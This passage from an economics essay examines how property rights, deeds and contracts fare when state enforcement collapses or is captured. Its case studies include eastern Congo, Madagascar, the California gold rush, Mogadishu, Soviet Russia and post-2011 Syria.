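Role-play of this kind can still reveal a flaw in a set of rules, as it did with the cheating host, because a flaw that any player exploits is real. It is much weaker evidence that the rules are safe. It cannot show how often people would steal, or what a capable system with its own goals would do when the stakes were real and nobody had written its character.

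### What armed groups protect

Field researchers can study people with something to lose, although they cannot turn court enforcement on and off. In *Essays on the Economics of Statelessness and State Formation*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2014) points out that economists usually assume a state able to enforce property rights, although many developing countries lack one. He has done much of his work in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where armed groups have controlled many villages and mines.

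His article *On the Origins of the State* (2020) examines when such a group stops raiding and settles down to tax. The economist Mancur Olson called a robber who does this a "stationary bandit". Such a robber takes less at a time and protects producers from other robbers, because he expects to be there for the next harvest.

Sánchez de la Sierra compared coltan, an ore used in electronics, with gold. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, so an armed group can tax it as it leaves the mine. When its price jumped in 2000, armed groups settled at coltan mines, protected them and taxed what came out. Gold is easy to hide, so when its price rose, they settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings and introduced taxes and permits there. People were on average better off under a stationary bandit from a militia or the Congolese army than without one. Much of the evidence comes from villagers'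 memories of events years earlier, so the exact dates and amounts are uncertain.

Like the king in Anderlini and colleagues' model, the armed groups protected whatever they could see and tax, regardless of deeds. So the owner of a warehouse or plantation might find an armed protector more easily than the owner of something portable.

### Contracts and disputes without impartial courts

Bukavu, also in eastern Congo, had a state with courts and officials, but it was unclear whom they would serve. *Whither Formal Contracts?* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2021) describes an experiment there in which merchants offered goods to buyers, who decided whether to buy and then whether to pay. The merchants sold prepaid phone cards door to door in November 2013, according to *Why no formal contracts?* (Kudo, 2024). Sánchez de la Sierra randomized whether the buyer had to sign a formal contract and which merchants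 met which buyers.

Several ethnic groups control the state there, and he calls their members "state-favoured". The merchants sold the same cards in the same city, but a contract reduced cheating by buyers, and so raised the merchant's profit, only if the merchant belonged to one of these groups. Buyers said they thought state-favoured merchants could enforce the contract and others could not.

Even among people the state favoured, contracts changed buyers' choices only when the buyer and merchant came from different groups. Within a group, buyers also expected the contract to be enforceable, but they already had to think of their reputation, so the contract added nothing. Contracts were therefore useful only between strangers who both had good standing with the state.

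The experiment involved small sums and few sellers. *Supplement to "Whither Formal Contracts?"* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2021) lists 20 merchants, of whom 55% were state-favoured, so the personal manner of one or two merchants could affect the comparison. In 12% of 958 encounters, the buyer thought the merchant worked for the government, which might have made a contract more frightening for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. Results could also differ for larger debts, since few people would go to court over a phone card.

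The merchants outside the favoured groups were in much the same position as the peasant in Hadfield and Weingast's model, except that the merchants were excluded through the state.

Neighbours can settle some disputes without a court. In Liberia, where quarrels over land are common, Blattman, Hartman and Blair (2014) studied a campaign that taught people to negotiate and mediate. The campaign trained about 15% of adults in 86 towns, selected at random from 246. A year later the trained towns had settled more of their land disputes and seen less violence, and people who had not attended benefited as well. But communities that had become better at agreeing on who was in the wrong also carried out more punishments outside the law.

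*Engineering Informal Institutions* (2021), a three-year follow-up by Hartman, Blair and Blattman, found that the fall in violent disputes had lasted but that the effects on property rights and investment were mixed. Residents with political connections felt more secure in their land, while those with few connections felt less secure. Weak claimants can keep the peace by giving way, so less fighting did not mean that everyone's claims were equally safe. The measures rely heavily on residents' own reports. United Nations peacekeepers were in the country throughout, so the towns did not have to hold off an army by themselves.

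### Land papers in Madagascar

*Is Land Titling in Sub-Saharan Africa Cost-Effective?* (Jacoby and Minten, 2007) estimates the effect of formal land titles around Lac Alaotra, Madagascar's main rice-growing area, where many farmers have titles and many do not. It uses a survey of 3,232 rice plots belonging to 1,604 households. Better farmers may be more likely to obtain titles, so a simple comparison could mistake the effect of skill for the effect of a title. The paper therefore compares titled and untitled plots belonging to the same household. Only 13% of households had both kinds, but these households owned about a fifth of the plots.

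Titles had no clear effect on yields or on whether farmers maintained their canals and embankments. Titled plots were worth about 6% more than untitled ones. Jacoby and Minten regard this as an upper limit, because farmers tend to seek titles for their better plots and the survey could not measure everything that makes a plot good. They cite differences in value of 40% to 80% in Asia and Latin America.

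A typical hectare was worth about $1,000, so a title added at most $60 per hectare. Obtaining a title took 24 steps and cost about $350, including bribes. Titling would therefore pay only for plots larger than about six hectares, and fewer than 3% of the plots were that large.

Jacoby and Minten explain the small premium with a formula that is also useful outside Madagascar. If a plot earns *p* a year, the owner's annual discount rate is *r*, and the chance of losing the plot in any year is *θ*, the plot is worth *p*/(*r* + *θ*). A title adds value by lowering *θ*. The table applies the formula to a plot that earns $100 a year, with *r* at 10%. For simplicity, it leaves out any extra investment that greater security might encourage.

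| Yearly chance of losing the plot | Value without a title | Gain if a title removes all the risk | Gain if a title removes a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $990 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | $909 | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | $500 | 100% | 5% |
| 30% | $250 | 300% | 8% |

Households around Lac Alaotra faced a very small risk of losing land because they lacked the right papers. When asked whether they had heard of this happening, 72% said never and another 19% said rarely. Jacoby and Minten think even 0.1% a year would be too high an estimate of the risk. A perfectly reliable title could therefore add very little.

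A title that still worked would be worth far more in a dangerous place. But in a collapse, the risk rises and the title becomes less able to reduce it, and the table shows that the second change can easily outweigh the first. A title that removes all of a 1% risk adds more value than one that removes only a tenth of a 30% risk.

Evidence from other countries suggests that the low premium in Madagascar is not a general rule. Copenhagen Consensus (2023), a think tank that compares the costs and benefits of policies, reports that more secure tenure raises farm output by 40% on average and urban land values by 25%. It cites land certificates in China and titles in Rwanda as successes. Both governments can enforce the documents they issue, which may be part of the reason. Jacoby and Minten point to Ethiopia, where the state has a history of redistributing land and research found that stronger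 land rights had a large effect on investment.

Despite the small premium, farmers at Lac Alaotra used documents constantly, though mostly ones that the courts did not treat as titles. Farmers call these *petits papiers*, or "little papers". The most common is a handwritten receipt for a sale. When people bought land from a distant relative, a neighbour or a stranger, 96% got a receipt, and in 89% of cases the village head had signed it in front of the parties. People who bought from close relatives were less likely to ask for the signature.

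The signature assures the buyer that the village regards the seller as the owner and that the seller has not already sold the plot to someone else. If the buyer later sells, the old receipt is usually the main proof of ownership. The village head's role resembles that of the institution without force in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

Jacoby and Minten found that plots with a receipt signed by the village head were not worth significantly more, and that a title was not worth significantly less to people who had such a receipt. The test was weak, however, because only 15% of purchased plots lacked a signed receipt, and most of those had an unsigned one. Most buyers did get the signature, which is better evidence that they valued it, though it does not show how much.

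### Protection from other people's paper

Farmers at Lac Alaotra did want formal titles. Owners had applied for one, or meant to, on 37% of untitled plots. Nine in ten farmers said that the main benefit was protection against rival claimants. Credit was not the reason, since titled plots were no more likely than similar untitled ones to serve as security for a loan. Most of those who knew of somebody losing land blamed large landowners or other powerful people, and farmers usually feared that such a person would use influence at the land office to obtain a false title.

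A title protects against this because the land office already has the plot in its records and would find it very hard to issue a second title for the same ground. That would explain why titles naming someone who had died (42% of cases) raised the value of a plot about as much as up-to-date titles did.

The formal title was therefore partly a defence against the titling system itself. Jacoby and Minten recognise that this could make titles wasteful for society even when each owner is wise to get one. It also means that collapse and capture would affect the two kinds of paper differently. If the land office closed, owners would lose the protection of the register, but the office could no longer issue false titles, which were one of the dangers the register guarded against. If somebody captured the office, the danger of false titles would grow, as it did under the simulated town's dishonest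 host.

Courts played a surprisingly small part in these cases. In Bukavu, a contract worked because the buyer believed the state would side with the merchant, and nobody had to test that belief in court. At Lac Alaotra, titles worked mainly through what officials would refuse to register, and receipts worked through the village. People relied less on any kind of document where they knew each other well, as they did within ethnic groups in Bukavu and among close relatives in Madagascar.

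A receipt signed by the village head could thus remain useful after the courts and the land office stop working, but only among people who know the signature and are still there to honour it. It offers little protection against the powerful outsiders whom the farmers feared most, and it would mean nothing to an armed group from another province. If fighting scatters the village, the neighbours who would have accepted the buyer's receipt may be gone.

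## Case reports of collapse

In Mogadishu, whole neighbourhoods scattered, and for most of the two decades after 1991 no state enforced anyone's deeds there. California's gold fields had no law of mine ownership for some years after 1848, and in 2023 fighters in Khartoum moved into other people's houses. In each place, somebody soon held the land or the buildings. People could no longer use old documents to remove the occupants, although buyers sometimes paid substantial sums for those documents later.

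### Gold on public land

In January 1848 James Marshall found gold at a sawmill he was building for the rancher John Sutter. Mexico ceded California to the United States nine days later. Ten days after that, the American military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mines and put nothing in their place. Until Congress recognised their claims in 1866, the miners were trespassers on federal land.

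The government could not have evicted the miners in the early years. Umbeck (1977) reports in *The California Gold Rush* that the number of soldiers in California fell from about 1,059 in April 1847 to about 660 in 1848. Mason had discharged some, but many others, who earned $7 a month, had deserted for the mines.

Sutter relied on a written agreement with the local Indians, who promised to respect his property around the mill in return for $200 a year in goods. Mason refused to confirm any right to the land, but Sutter and Marshall used the agreement to demand up to half of what the miners found. Some miners paid. Sutter and Marshall later reduced the share to a third, but the charge ended in the summer of 1848, when a party from Oregon refused to pay anything. Hadfield and Weingast's model allows for compliance to end this suddenly, since miners had paid until someone tested whether refusing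 had any consequences.

There was little violence that year, although nearly every miner carried a gun. Umbeck attributes this to gold land still being plentiful, which made it easier to move upstream than to fight. That changed in 1849, when tens of thousands of people arrived. Miners in each area began to meet and adopt codes for their "mining district". The code for Jackass Gulch allowed each person one claim by occupation, up to 100 feet square, and left disputes to a jury of five. Once there was enough water to work a claim, a miner who stayed away for five days without a good excuse lost it.

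### How secure the claims were

Umbeck presents these codes as contracts that created private property where there had been none. If nobody can be kept off a gold field, people keep arriving until each earns no more than he could elsewhere, and the extra value of the land is lost. Exclusive claims prevent this, but agreeing on them and defending them takes resources. Umbeck assumes that the resources needed rise more slowly than the value of the land, so miners will make such contracts once the land is valuable enough.

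On this account, the contracts rest on force. Without an agreement, violence would decide who got what, and if the miners were about equally able to fight, the larger group would win. A majority vote gives the same result without the violence. A claim could therefore be safe from any single intruder but not from a larger group. On one river bar, the first arrivals had taken large claims. Newcomers later outnumbered them, called a meeting and voted to cut every claim to forty feet, and the holders had to accept it.

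Umbeck nevertheless thinks the claims were secure. He points out that miners spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on ditches and sluices that might earn nothing for months or years, and that they bought and sold rich claims for thousands. When the 1866 act let them obtain full federal title, they patented only four claims by 1867 and six more in 1869 and 1870. California's gold output also stayed between about $17 million and $18 million a year before and after the act, which suggests that federal protection added nothing.

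*Order Without Law* (Clay and Wright, 2004) argues that the mining codes gave as much attention to the rights of claim-jumpers as to those of claim-holders, and that the result was "chronic insecurity and litigation". A claim-jumper took over a claim that he said the holder had abandoned. The codes treated him as a legitimate entrant rather than the thief of popular image, and jumping was the most common way to acquire a claim.

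Their reason is that miners, unlike farmers, were racing to find one of a few rich deposits. A miner usually worked a claim only until he knew it was poor, then looked for a better one, so he expected to be a claim jumper about as often as a claim holder. People without claims could also attend the meetings, and they were unlikely to vote to let the first arrivals keep everything.

Clay and Wright (2012), in *Gold Rush Legacy*, tabulate the provisions of 52 mining codes from 1850 to 1852. All of them limited the size of claims, 47 limited how many a person could hold by occupation, and 42 required the holder to work the claim. Only 24 said how to settle disputes, and four defined abandonment. Most districts therefore made a claim depend on continued work without saying exactly when it lapsed. Miners often argued over whether illness or a lack of water excused an absence. A holder who wanted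 his claim back had to prove that he had followed the work rules, even if he had been there first.

The rules could also change quickly. In December 1850 the Gold Mountain district let miners hold claims until April without working them or leaving tools there. A year later, its revised code required miners to record their claims by a deadline or forfeit them.

The legal historian Andrea McDowell, in a chapter of Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012), compares an early mining claim to an armchair in a coffee shop. A customer can keep the chair during a short absence by leaving a coat on it, but not for the whole afternoon. Miners held their claims in a similar way by leaving tools in the hole. McDowell also objects to Umbeck's account of force, which treats fighting as time taken away from mining, because a miner who fights also risks being shot. American miners hardly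 fought one another over claims, though they did use force to drive out other ethnic groups.

McDowell finds similar rules in recent gold rushes in Brazil and Africa, where miners mostly ignore the state and what violence there is tends to be between tribes or ethnic groups. This makes it less likely that the Californian rules came from a special American respect for law. It also fits Hadfield and Weingast's point that an order without a state need only protect the people whose help it requires.

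Much of the dispute is about what "secure" means. Clay and Wright agree that the codes kept violence down and let people mine. Miners were fairly safe while they were digging but had very little protection when they were absent, even if the recorder's book listed their claims.

Umbeck's evidence is weaker against this version of his critics' view. Few miners would pay for permanent title to a hole they expected to leave within weeks. The 1866 act also measured claims by their length along a vein, which did little for someone washing river gravel. The most expensive projects, such as diverting a river, belonged to companies, and McDowell notes that their disputes produced a great deal of litigation. Some of the investment that Umbeck credits to the miners' own rules may therefore have depended on the courts.

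The surviving codes cannot show how often holders lost claims they wanted to keep. Clay and Wright's full collection covers about 30% of all districts, and fires destroyed many of the earliest records. Written codes are also poor evidence of what miners did. McDowell thinks miners largely ignored the requirement to register.

The miners' papers gained most of their legal force when the state arrived. In 1851 California told its courts to admit the districts' customs and rules as evidence, and Congress later built federal mining law on them. Both governments thus recognized the documents that the people in possession had written.

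### Squatters on the ranches

Clay (2005), in *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence*, describes how squatters settled on California farmland that others held under Spanish and Mexican grants, while the United States checked those grants. The grants covered about 750 large ranches and more than twelve million acres, and the United States had promised by treaty to respect them. An 1851 act required each owner to prove the grant to a commission and often then to the courts, and it took seventeen years on average to receive a federal patent. The squatters hoped that the grants would fail, since they could then buy up to 160 acres each from the government at $1.25 an acre.

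Enforcement collapsed only partially in California, because courts sat throughout and would enforce a contract. Evicting squatters, however, was difficult and expensive, and in one district court the judge sided against the owner in 10 of 47 cases. A landholder in Santa Cruz County sued over a meadow and found that every juror belonged to the Squatters' League. In 1861, squatters armed with a cannon refused to leave the Chabolla ranch even though the United States Supreme Court had upheld the owner's title. The sheriff's posse deserted him, and the squatters marched through San Jose.

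Leases were rare, even though a cheap one would seem to have suited both sides. The owner would have received some rent, and the squatter could have planted crops or built a barn without fear of eviction. Clay found squatters on 71 ranches but leases on only 13 of them, and even there probably only a few squatters signed. Thomas Larkin, who owned several ranches, offered rents too low to cover the cost of writing the contract, and most of his squatters still refused.

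Clay thinks pressure from neighbours was one reason some squatters did not take leases. A squatter on Larkin's land who openly supported Larkin's title wrote to him that this had made enemies of all but one of the neighbours. Leases were also rarer in densely populated counties, where squatters could watch each other more easily. Other squatters may have been waiting for favourable court rulings, or may have sincerely believed that huge private ranches were un-American and that the land was public.

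Owners had reason to hesitate before paying squatters to leave. A Captain Folsom paid one group, and they moved straight to another of his properties.

Squatters bought land on 18 of the 71 ranches, usually after the owner's grant had been confirmed. In 1856 Larkin's manager reported that squatters on nearby ranches were "now beginning to want to buy", at $15 to $20 an acre. The deeds had been just as genuine when nobody would sign a lease, but they were now more likely to be enforced.

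Clay recorded violence on 14 of the 71 ranches. She suggests that some squatters fought to show they were willing to do more damage, so that the owner would pay them for their houses and fences. The share is uncertain because newspapers reported armed stand-offs but mostly ignored families who packed up and left. This problem affects her farming figures less. Counties with land grants produced markedly less per acre than other counties in 1860, and the gap shrank over the next thirty years as the courts settled who owned what. Farmers in those counties tended to grow wheat, which brought in money at the end of the season they sowed it.

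The government eventually issued 551 patents, covering 8.9 million acres, so most of the old grants became good titles. The people who benefited were often not the families who had received the grants. By 1852 non-Mexicans already owned 42% of the claims, and buying one meant, as Clay puts it, buying a lawsuit. Such a title was worth most to someone who could pay lawyers for years while the land earned almost nothing.

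### Houses in Mogadishu

Rebel militias drove President Siyad Barre out of Mogadishu in January 1991 and then turned on members of rival clans. Families fled to wherever their own clan was strong, and people from the Hawiye clans, which now dominated the city, moved into the empty houses. *Land Matters in Mogadishu* (Rift Valley Institute and Heritage Institute for Policy Studies, 2017) describes what became of these houses, based mainly on more than fifty interviews in 2014 with people in land disputes, displaced people facing eviction, clan elders, lawyers and land brokers. It largely omits owners who never tried to return, so it probably makes recovery look more common than it was.

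Clan protection replaced the police. People from other clans began to return within a few years, but as guests, protected by relatives or business partners from a stronger clan. Disputes went to elders, who applied *xeer*, the customary law within and between clans. The elders could help the two sides negotiate, or hear both and propose a settlement. Their decision took effect if both sides accepted it or a clan militia was ready to impose it, so small clans had little chance against large ones. *Xeer* is also poorly suited to deciding which individual owns a house, because it treats a wrong as a matter between groups, and the wrongdoer's clan usually pays the compensation.

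From the mid-1990s, some owners nevertheless got their houses back. Those with maternal relatives or old friends in the right clan asked elders to approach the occupiers. The owner then paid the occupier a fee for "services" in looking after the house, which let both sides keep their dignity. Most occupiers refused to discuss leaving, and even asking could be dangerous. Many of the owners who succeeded sold at once because they doubted they could keep the property.

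Armed occupiers also gave reasons for keeping the property. Some said that the owners had been Barre's cronies and had stolen the land themselves. Others said that they had spent more on repairs than the house was worth, or that an owner who had stayed away for so long had given it up. Californian miners had written a similar rule about abandonment into their codes, but in Somalia the argument had no basis in law.

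Peace agreements in 1993, 1994 and 2000 all promised to return property to its owners, but nobody carried out the promises. The Islamic courts came closer to doing so. They had developed in the 1990s with funding from Mogadishu's businesses and had militias to enforce their rulings, and in 2006 they took control of the whole city. A former senior judge said that one of the courts settled about 600 property cases that year. People obeyed partly because they thought the judges were honest and partly because they feared the militia. Ethiopian troops ended the courts' control of the city in December.

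### Trade without a state

Trade had recovered much sooner than property. In the late 1990s, while militias still divided the city, imports and money from Somalis abroad were fuelling an economic revival. *Xeer*, or customary law, works better for unpaid debts than for disputes over houses. If a trader cheats someone from another clan, his clan may have to pay, so his relatives have a reason to restrain him. Traders also expect to deal with each other again, so a boycott has some force. Businesses could also turn to the Islamic courts they funded.

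A phone company can enforce its contracts with little outside help, because it can remotely cut off customers who don't pay, or charge them in advance. Somali phone companies grew in these years under several rival authorities and, for long periods, under none. They still needed whoever controlled the district to protect their cables, masts and buildings.

Buying land was hard even for a rich firm. One large money-transfer company wanted a property on a prestigious road and asked the neighbours who owned it. They confirmed that the seller had inherited it from his father. The company bought it and started building. Some months later, the seller's brother arrived from abroad with the original deeds and said he had bought out the seller's share and was the true owner.

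### What the old deeds were good for

The company had relied on neighbours because documents in Mogadishu were unreliable. One section of the city's main market specialised in forgeries, and some forgers aged their paper with black tea. But in Hodan district, according to a group of elders, 90% of the residents had fled, and nobody was left to confirm who had lived where.

Mogadishu's land registers survived because employees of the old land department took them home when the fighting began, and later turned them into a business. The public record became private property, and the city came to depend on the honesty of the man who holds the main register and on his copy. He has moved abroad after repeated death threats but keeps an office in Mogadishu. A customer pays $100 to register a request, then a further fee based on the value of the land, and the office receives a scan of the entry.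 A committee that advised the courts on land disputes used the same service.

A genuine deed could be valuable once people expected it to be recognized. In 2001 a weak transitional government, which controlled only parts of the city, issued deeds for a number of plots in Hodan. Almost ten years later the original owner returned with deeds from Barre's time. The residents accepted that his papers were better than theirs and offered to buy the land again. After long talks between their elders, the two sides agreed on a price closer to what the residents had first paid than to what the plots were now worth.

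Here the occupiers paid the owner, the reverse of the earlier bargains over houses. The owners held the same kind of old deed in both cases, but the residents in Hodan also depended on government documents themselves, and by then it was easier to imagine a government that would enforce them.

An unenforced deed can still have a price. Suppose that an occupier is living in a house worth $100,000 while he bargains with its owner, and that both see a one-in-five chance that a court will eventually return it to her. Buying out her claim is then worth up to $20,000 to him. If she would have to spend $8,000 on lawyers and bribes to pursue the case, the claim is worth $12,000 to her, and any price between $12,000 and $20,000 suits both. He will offer less if he thinks her deed may be forged or that a brother may turn up with another, and nothing if he is sure that no court will ever act.

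Deeds remained unreliable after the courts returned. In 2014 an estimated 80% of the cases before the Supreme Court in Mogadishu concerned land. The chief justice said in an interview that more than half the judges in the region were corrupt. One litigant said that an opponent had bribed court staff to hand over the litigant's original deeds from the case file, and another refused to bring his deeds to court for fear of losing them. Winners still needed the district police to enforce judgments, and powerful occupiers could stop the police from acting. Rift Valley Institute and Heritage Institute for Policy Studies quote a local saying that anyone who makes a claim, however unjust, will get something out of it. This is consistent with the calculation above if fighting a false claim costs as much as paying it off.

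Long possession also became less safe as the state grew stronger. In October 2024 residents of Kalluunka, a neighbourhood where thousands of families had lived for decades, were told to leave, according to Geeska's *Mogadishu's land reclamation drive exposes deep corruption scandal*. Earlier that year police with bulldozers had demolished homes elsewhere in Mogadishu, saying the homes stood on government land.

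These cases support the view that possession decides who uses an asset during a collapse and documents affect the bargaining afterwards. They cannot show how often this holds. Researchers chose California and Mogadishu partly because people there left codes, letters and lawsuits, or came back to argue. In both places, a state either arrived or seemed likely to. Where nobody expects one, people have less reason to keep their deeds, and there may be no bargaining to record. The effect of a deed is also hard to separate from that of its owner's connections. Prominent families in Mogadishu often recovered their houses fairly smoothly because neighbours and local power brokers already knew where they had lived.

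Khartoum has gone through the first part of this sequence. After war broke out between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in April 2023, RSF fighters took over much of the city and moved into houses whose owners had fled. The army demanded in talks that they leave, but they stayed until it drove them out in the spring of 2025. Owners who return still have to prove which house is theirs. If Mogadishu is a guide, this will be hardest where the land records are damaged and everyone on the street has fled, and a safe copy of the register could then be worth more than the deed.

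## Case reports of capture

When a state's enforcement is captured, officials keep working, but for whoever has taken control. Property records typically survive but list someone else as the owner, as often happens in Damascus, whereas an owner returning to Khartoum may find no record of who owned a house. Those who take control have treated old titles in different ways. The Bolsheviks cancelled them. Bashar al-Assad's officials in Syria and paramilitaries in Colombia produced valid papers for the people who took the land. Vladimir Putin left Carlsberg and Danone as the legal owners of businesses they no longer ran.

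### Cancelled titles in Soviet Russia

The Bolsheviks took power in Petrograd in November 1917. Their Decree on Land, adopted the next day, abolished landlords' ownership without compensation and handed the estates to local land committees and peasant councils. Peasants carried out most of the seizures themselves. Many villages had begun seizing estates months earlier, when the previous government was losing control of the countryside, so the decree partly legalized seizures that had already happened.

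In the cities the new government depended on existing staff. State Bank employees refused to release money to it until armed men came to collect. In December the government nationalised the private banks and abolished the existing courts, which left owners nowhere to sue. It also ordered people who rented safe-deposit boxes to bring their keys for an inspection, and confiscated the contents if they stayed away. Two months later it repudiated the tsarist government's bonds.

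Factories were harder to take over because the state had too few people who could run them. A decree of 28 June 1918 nationalised the large firms in most industries, but it let the former owners keep each firm on a rent-free lease until officials issued a specific order for it. Until then the owners had to keep financing the business and could still draw its income. An owner who was useful to the state could therefore lose legal title but keep running the firm, at least for some months. Managers and staff became state employees and could be brought before a revolutionary tribunal for leaving their posts.

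By late 1920 the Soviet government had extended nationalisation to workshops with more than ten workers, or more than five if they had an engine. Officials could not have managed all these workshops. In his economic history of the Soviet Union, Alec Nove cites a 1920 census that found about 37,000 nationalised enterprises, more than 5,000 of them with a single worker.

Output fell sharply under "War Communism", when the state also requisitioned grain and banned most private trade. By Nove's figures, industry in 1921 produced 31% of what it had in 1913, large-scale industry 21% and agriculture 60%. These figures don't isolate the effect of expropriation, because Russia was at war for most of the period.

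The economic historians Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison reconstructed Russia's national income for 1913 to 1928. They found that the economy did better in the First World War than earlier scholars had thought, and worse in the civil war. They estimate that income per head was down by about a fifth in 1917 and by more than half in 1919, so most of the fall came after the Bolsheviks took over. But the Bolsheviks nationalised large industry in the same weeks of 1918 that the civil war spread, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Hostile armies cut Soviet factories off from Donets coal, Baku oil and Central Asian cotton, and a mill without cotton would have stopped whoever owned it.

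In 1921 the Soviet government legalised private trade and let small businesses reopen, but it kept the large factories. By the later 1920s, according to official figures, those factories were producing about as much as before the war. Since they recovered under state ownership, state ownership alone cannot explain most of the earlier slump.

Peasants' fear of losing the next harvest to grain requisitioning probably did more damage than the change in who owned the factories. Armed detachments took whatever they classed as surplus, so a peasant who sowed more could expect to lose more, and the sown area shrank. Piccione and Rubinstein's clerk has the same reason not to repair a roof the sergeant can take. But the war also took horses and men off the land, and drought ruined the 1921 harvest, so no one can reliably estimate how much of the damage expropriation caused.

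### Lawful dispossession in Syria

Assad's government kept the courts, the land registry and the language of property law, and used them against owners after the 2011 uprising. *Reclaiming What Was Taken* (2025), a study by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes the main measures, drawing on 40 interviews and on court and government documents.

| Measure | What it allowed | Difficulty for an absent owner |
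|---|---|---|
| Law 19 and Decree 63 (2012) | Officials could freeze the property of terrorism suspects, and a special court could confiscate it | "Terrorism" covered political and humanitarian work, and there was no effective appeal |
| Decree 66 (2012) | The state could redevelop two zones in Damascus and turn ownership into shares | Short deadlines to prove ownership |
| Law 33 (2017) | Courts could rebuild lost or destroyed land records | Short periods for objections, in proceedings the owner might never hear about |
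| Law 35 (2017) | The defence minister could seize property from men who had avoided military service | The owner had to pay $8,000 or risk returning |
| Law 10 (2018) | The state could create redevelopment zones anywhere in the country | 30 days to prove ownership |

A Californian miner could lose his claim by staying away for five days. The Syrian measures also penalised absence, but the government had often caused the absence. People who had fled to avoid arrest had to choose between risking arrest and losing their houses. According to official figures cited by PAX, at least 91,000 people were under asset seizure orders at some point between 2012 and 2024.

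Marota City, a development of towers in south-western Damascus, was the best-known use of Decree 66. Dupont de Dinechin (2026) reports in *In Syria's ‘Little Dubai,’ Evicted Families Are Still Fighting for Justice* that it and a sister project had displaced about 7,500 families by 2017. Landowners received shares that they could sell or pool with others to obtain a building plot, but they then had to find partners and pay for construction. She cites a Carnegie Endowment study that found the shares came to only about 17% of the land's value once officials had valued it and deducted costs.

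Residents could also qualify for alternative housing, but not if they were absent when inspectors visited. Of the 7,500 families, 5,500 were entitled to new homes but had not received them by May 2024. The other 2,000 had received no housing, compensation or rent allowance.

### How a stolen house acquired a deed

Private gangs with official connections used the same institutions to take individual houses. They looked for an empty home, collected any papers they could find and forged contracts for a series of sales, with the real owner as the first seller. The last "buyer" then asked a court to confirm the purchase. PAX reports that courts often did so on the word of staged witnesses, without checking signatures or fingerprints. The judgment gave the "buyer" a basis for changing the register.

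The owner could seldom intervene. In True Story Award's *Syrian refugees’ homes in the hands of fraudsters linked to intelligence services*, the judge Anwar Majni explains that Syrians abroad needed security clearance to appoint a lawyer, which the government refused to its opponents. Majni also points to corruption among officials, whose pay had fallen below $20 a month.

Reselling a stolen home made the theft much harder to reverse. According to Syria Direct's *With government complicity, Syrians’ property falls victim to forgery*, an owner cannot recover a home from a buyer who knew nothing of the forgery, and can only claim the price from the people who sold it. To get the home back, the owner has to prove that the buyer acted in bad faith. This rule is reasonable in peacetime because it lets people trust the register, but it gave thieves a strong reason to resell quickly.

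A flat in the al-Mazzeh district of Damascus shows how much a deed mattered even to people who could seize property by force. Its owner, Ramadan, had gone into exile, and in 2014 a branch of military intelligence evicted the family sheltering there and moved in one of its agents. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Housing Crisis in Post-Assad Syria*, a well-connected loyalist approached Ramadan's elderly father seven years later, warned that the branch was about to auction the flat, and offered to prevent this if the father gave him power of attorney. The loyalist then put the deed in his own name and claimed to have sold the flat to someone else. The deed let him turn possession into something he could sell, whereas an occupier in Mogadishu had little use for one.

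*Residential Property Claims in Syria*, by the Syrian investigative journalism unit SIRAJ, cites the unit's earlier work with *The Guardian*, which identified more than 20 forgery networks linked to the security services. Nobody knows how many houses the networks took, because Syria has no central record of the court cases.

### Missing and rival records

War also destroyed records, which made forgery easier. In Daraya, outside Damascus, the files of the notary and the religious court burned during the siege of 2013 to 2016. A justice ministry circular of November 2025 lets notary offices restore a lost document only from a certified true copy. Anyone without such a copy has to go to court.

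Abdulhadi Abu Harb returned to Daraya that autumn and found strangers in both of his family's houses. One of the houses had changed hands several times through forged contracts. But an official at the Damascus registration directorate told SIRAJ that his case looked simple and might not even need to go to court, because the land registry should still hold the title and contracts made outside the registry had no legal value. Owners in informal districts never had a registered title to rely on. One man who bought a flat in such a district in 2010 returned to find a family living there who said they had paid a broker for it. His seller had died, and he has no contract. A court might accept an old electricity or water meter in his name as evidence.

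Elsewhere the problem is too many authorities. Assad's government, opposition groups and the Kurdish-led administration in the north-east all ran offices during the war, and officials still do not consistently recognise one another's documents. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Information, Counselling, and Legal Assistance (ICLA) programme Legal Needs Assessment* (2026) describes a woman in a camp in the north-east whose papers carry stamps that nobody accepts any more. She thought about travelling to the city to replace them, but when others in the camp had tried, officials had sent them from office to office and asked for originals they had lost when they fled. People had dealt with whichever authority controlled their area, and its defeat or isolation could make their documents useless elsewhere.

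### Syria since December 2024

After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities froze property transfers almost at once so that nobody could rush to register stolen houses. The freeze protected absent owners, but it also disrupted legitimate sales and pushed people towards informal contracts, which will presumably cause disputes later.

Several governors set up committees that could return a house without a trial if the seizure was blatant and the owner had good documents. The committees handled these simple cases fairly quickly. ACHR (2026), a position paper by a human rights group, cites a lawyer's estimate that over 90% of violations in Aleppo are not so simple, because of forged deeds, contested sales or missing papers. Some owners changed the locks or asked relatives to move in instead of waiting for a committee, which works best where nobody else claims the house.

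In May 2025 the interim president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, issued a decree cancelling the finance ministry's "precautionary" seizure orders from the Assad years, but this did not always release the property. A widow told ACHR that she had spent five months and a lot of money getting one order lifted, and that an official who wanted a bribe called it "just help". The decree also left out confiscations by the Terrorism Court. Parliament did not address those until September 2026, when it approved a bill to abolish the court, annul the effects of its unjust rulings and return what it had confiscated, according to SANA's *People’s Assembly unanimously approves bill abolishing Terrorism Court* (2026).

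Designated civil courts in Syria have handled wartime property disputes since October 2025. They still have to distinguish people who took part in a fraud from people who bought in good faith, Jairoudieh (2026) reports for the state news agency in *Syrians navigate legal maze to reclaim seized property*. Losing a deed does not end ownership, and judges can consider tax papers, inheritance records and earlier rulings. In November 2026 parliament approved a bill abolishing provisions that had barred people from suing, according to Attal (2026) in *People's Assembly approves law abolishing provisions blocking right to litigation*.

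The new government has been much less willing to undo redevelopment. It suspended Marota City in 2025, but the head of investments at the Damascus governorate told Dupont de Dinechin in 2026 that the vision was "the same, but better", with wider streets. One former resident visits the concrete slab where his villa stood, among new apartment towers. In *Syrian Arab Republic*, a statement from September 2026, three UN human rights experts urged the government to suspend Decree 66 and Law 10. They noted that the interim constitution cancels "exceptional laws" that harmed Syrians, but that the government has never listed them, so they concluded that the old legislation still applies.

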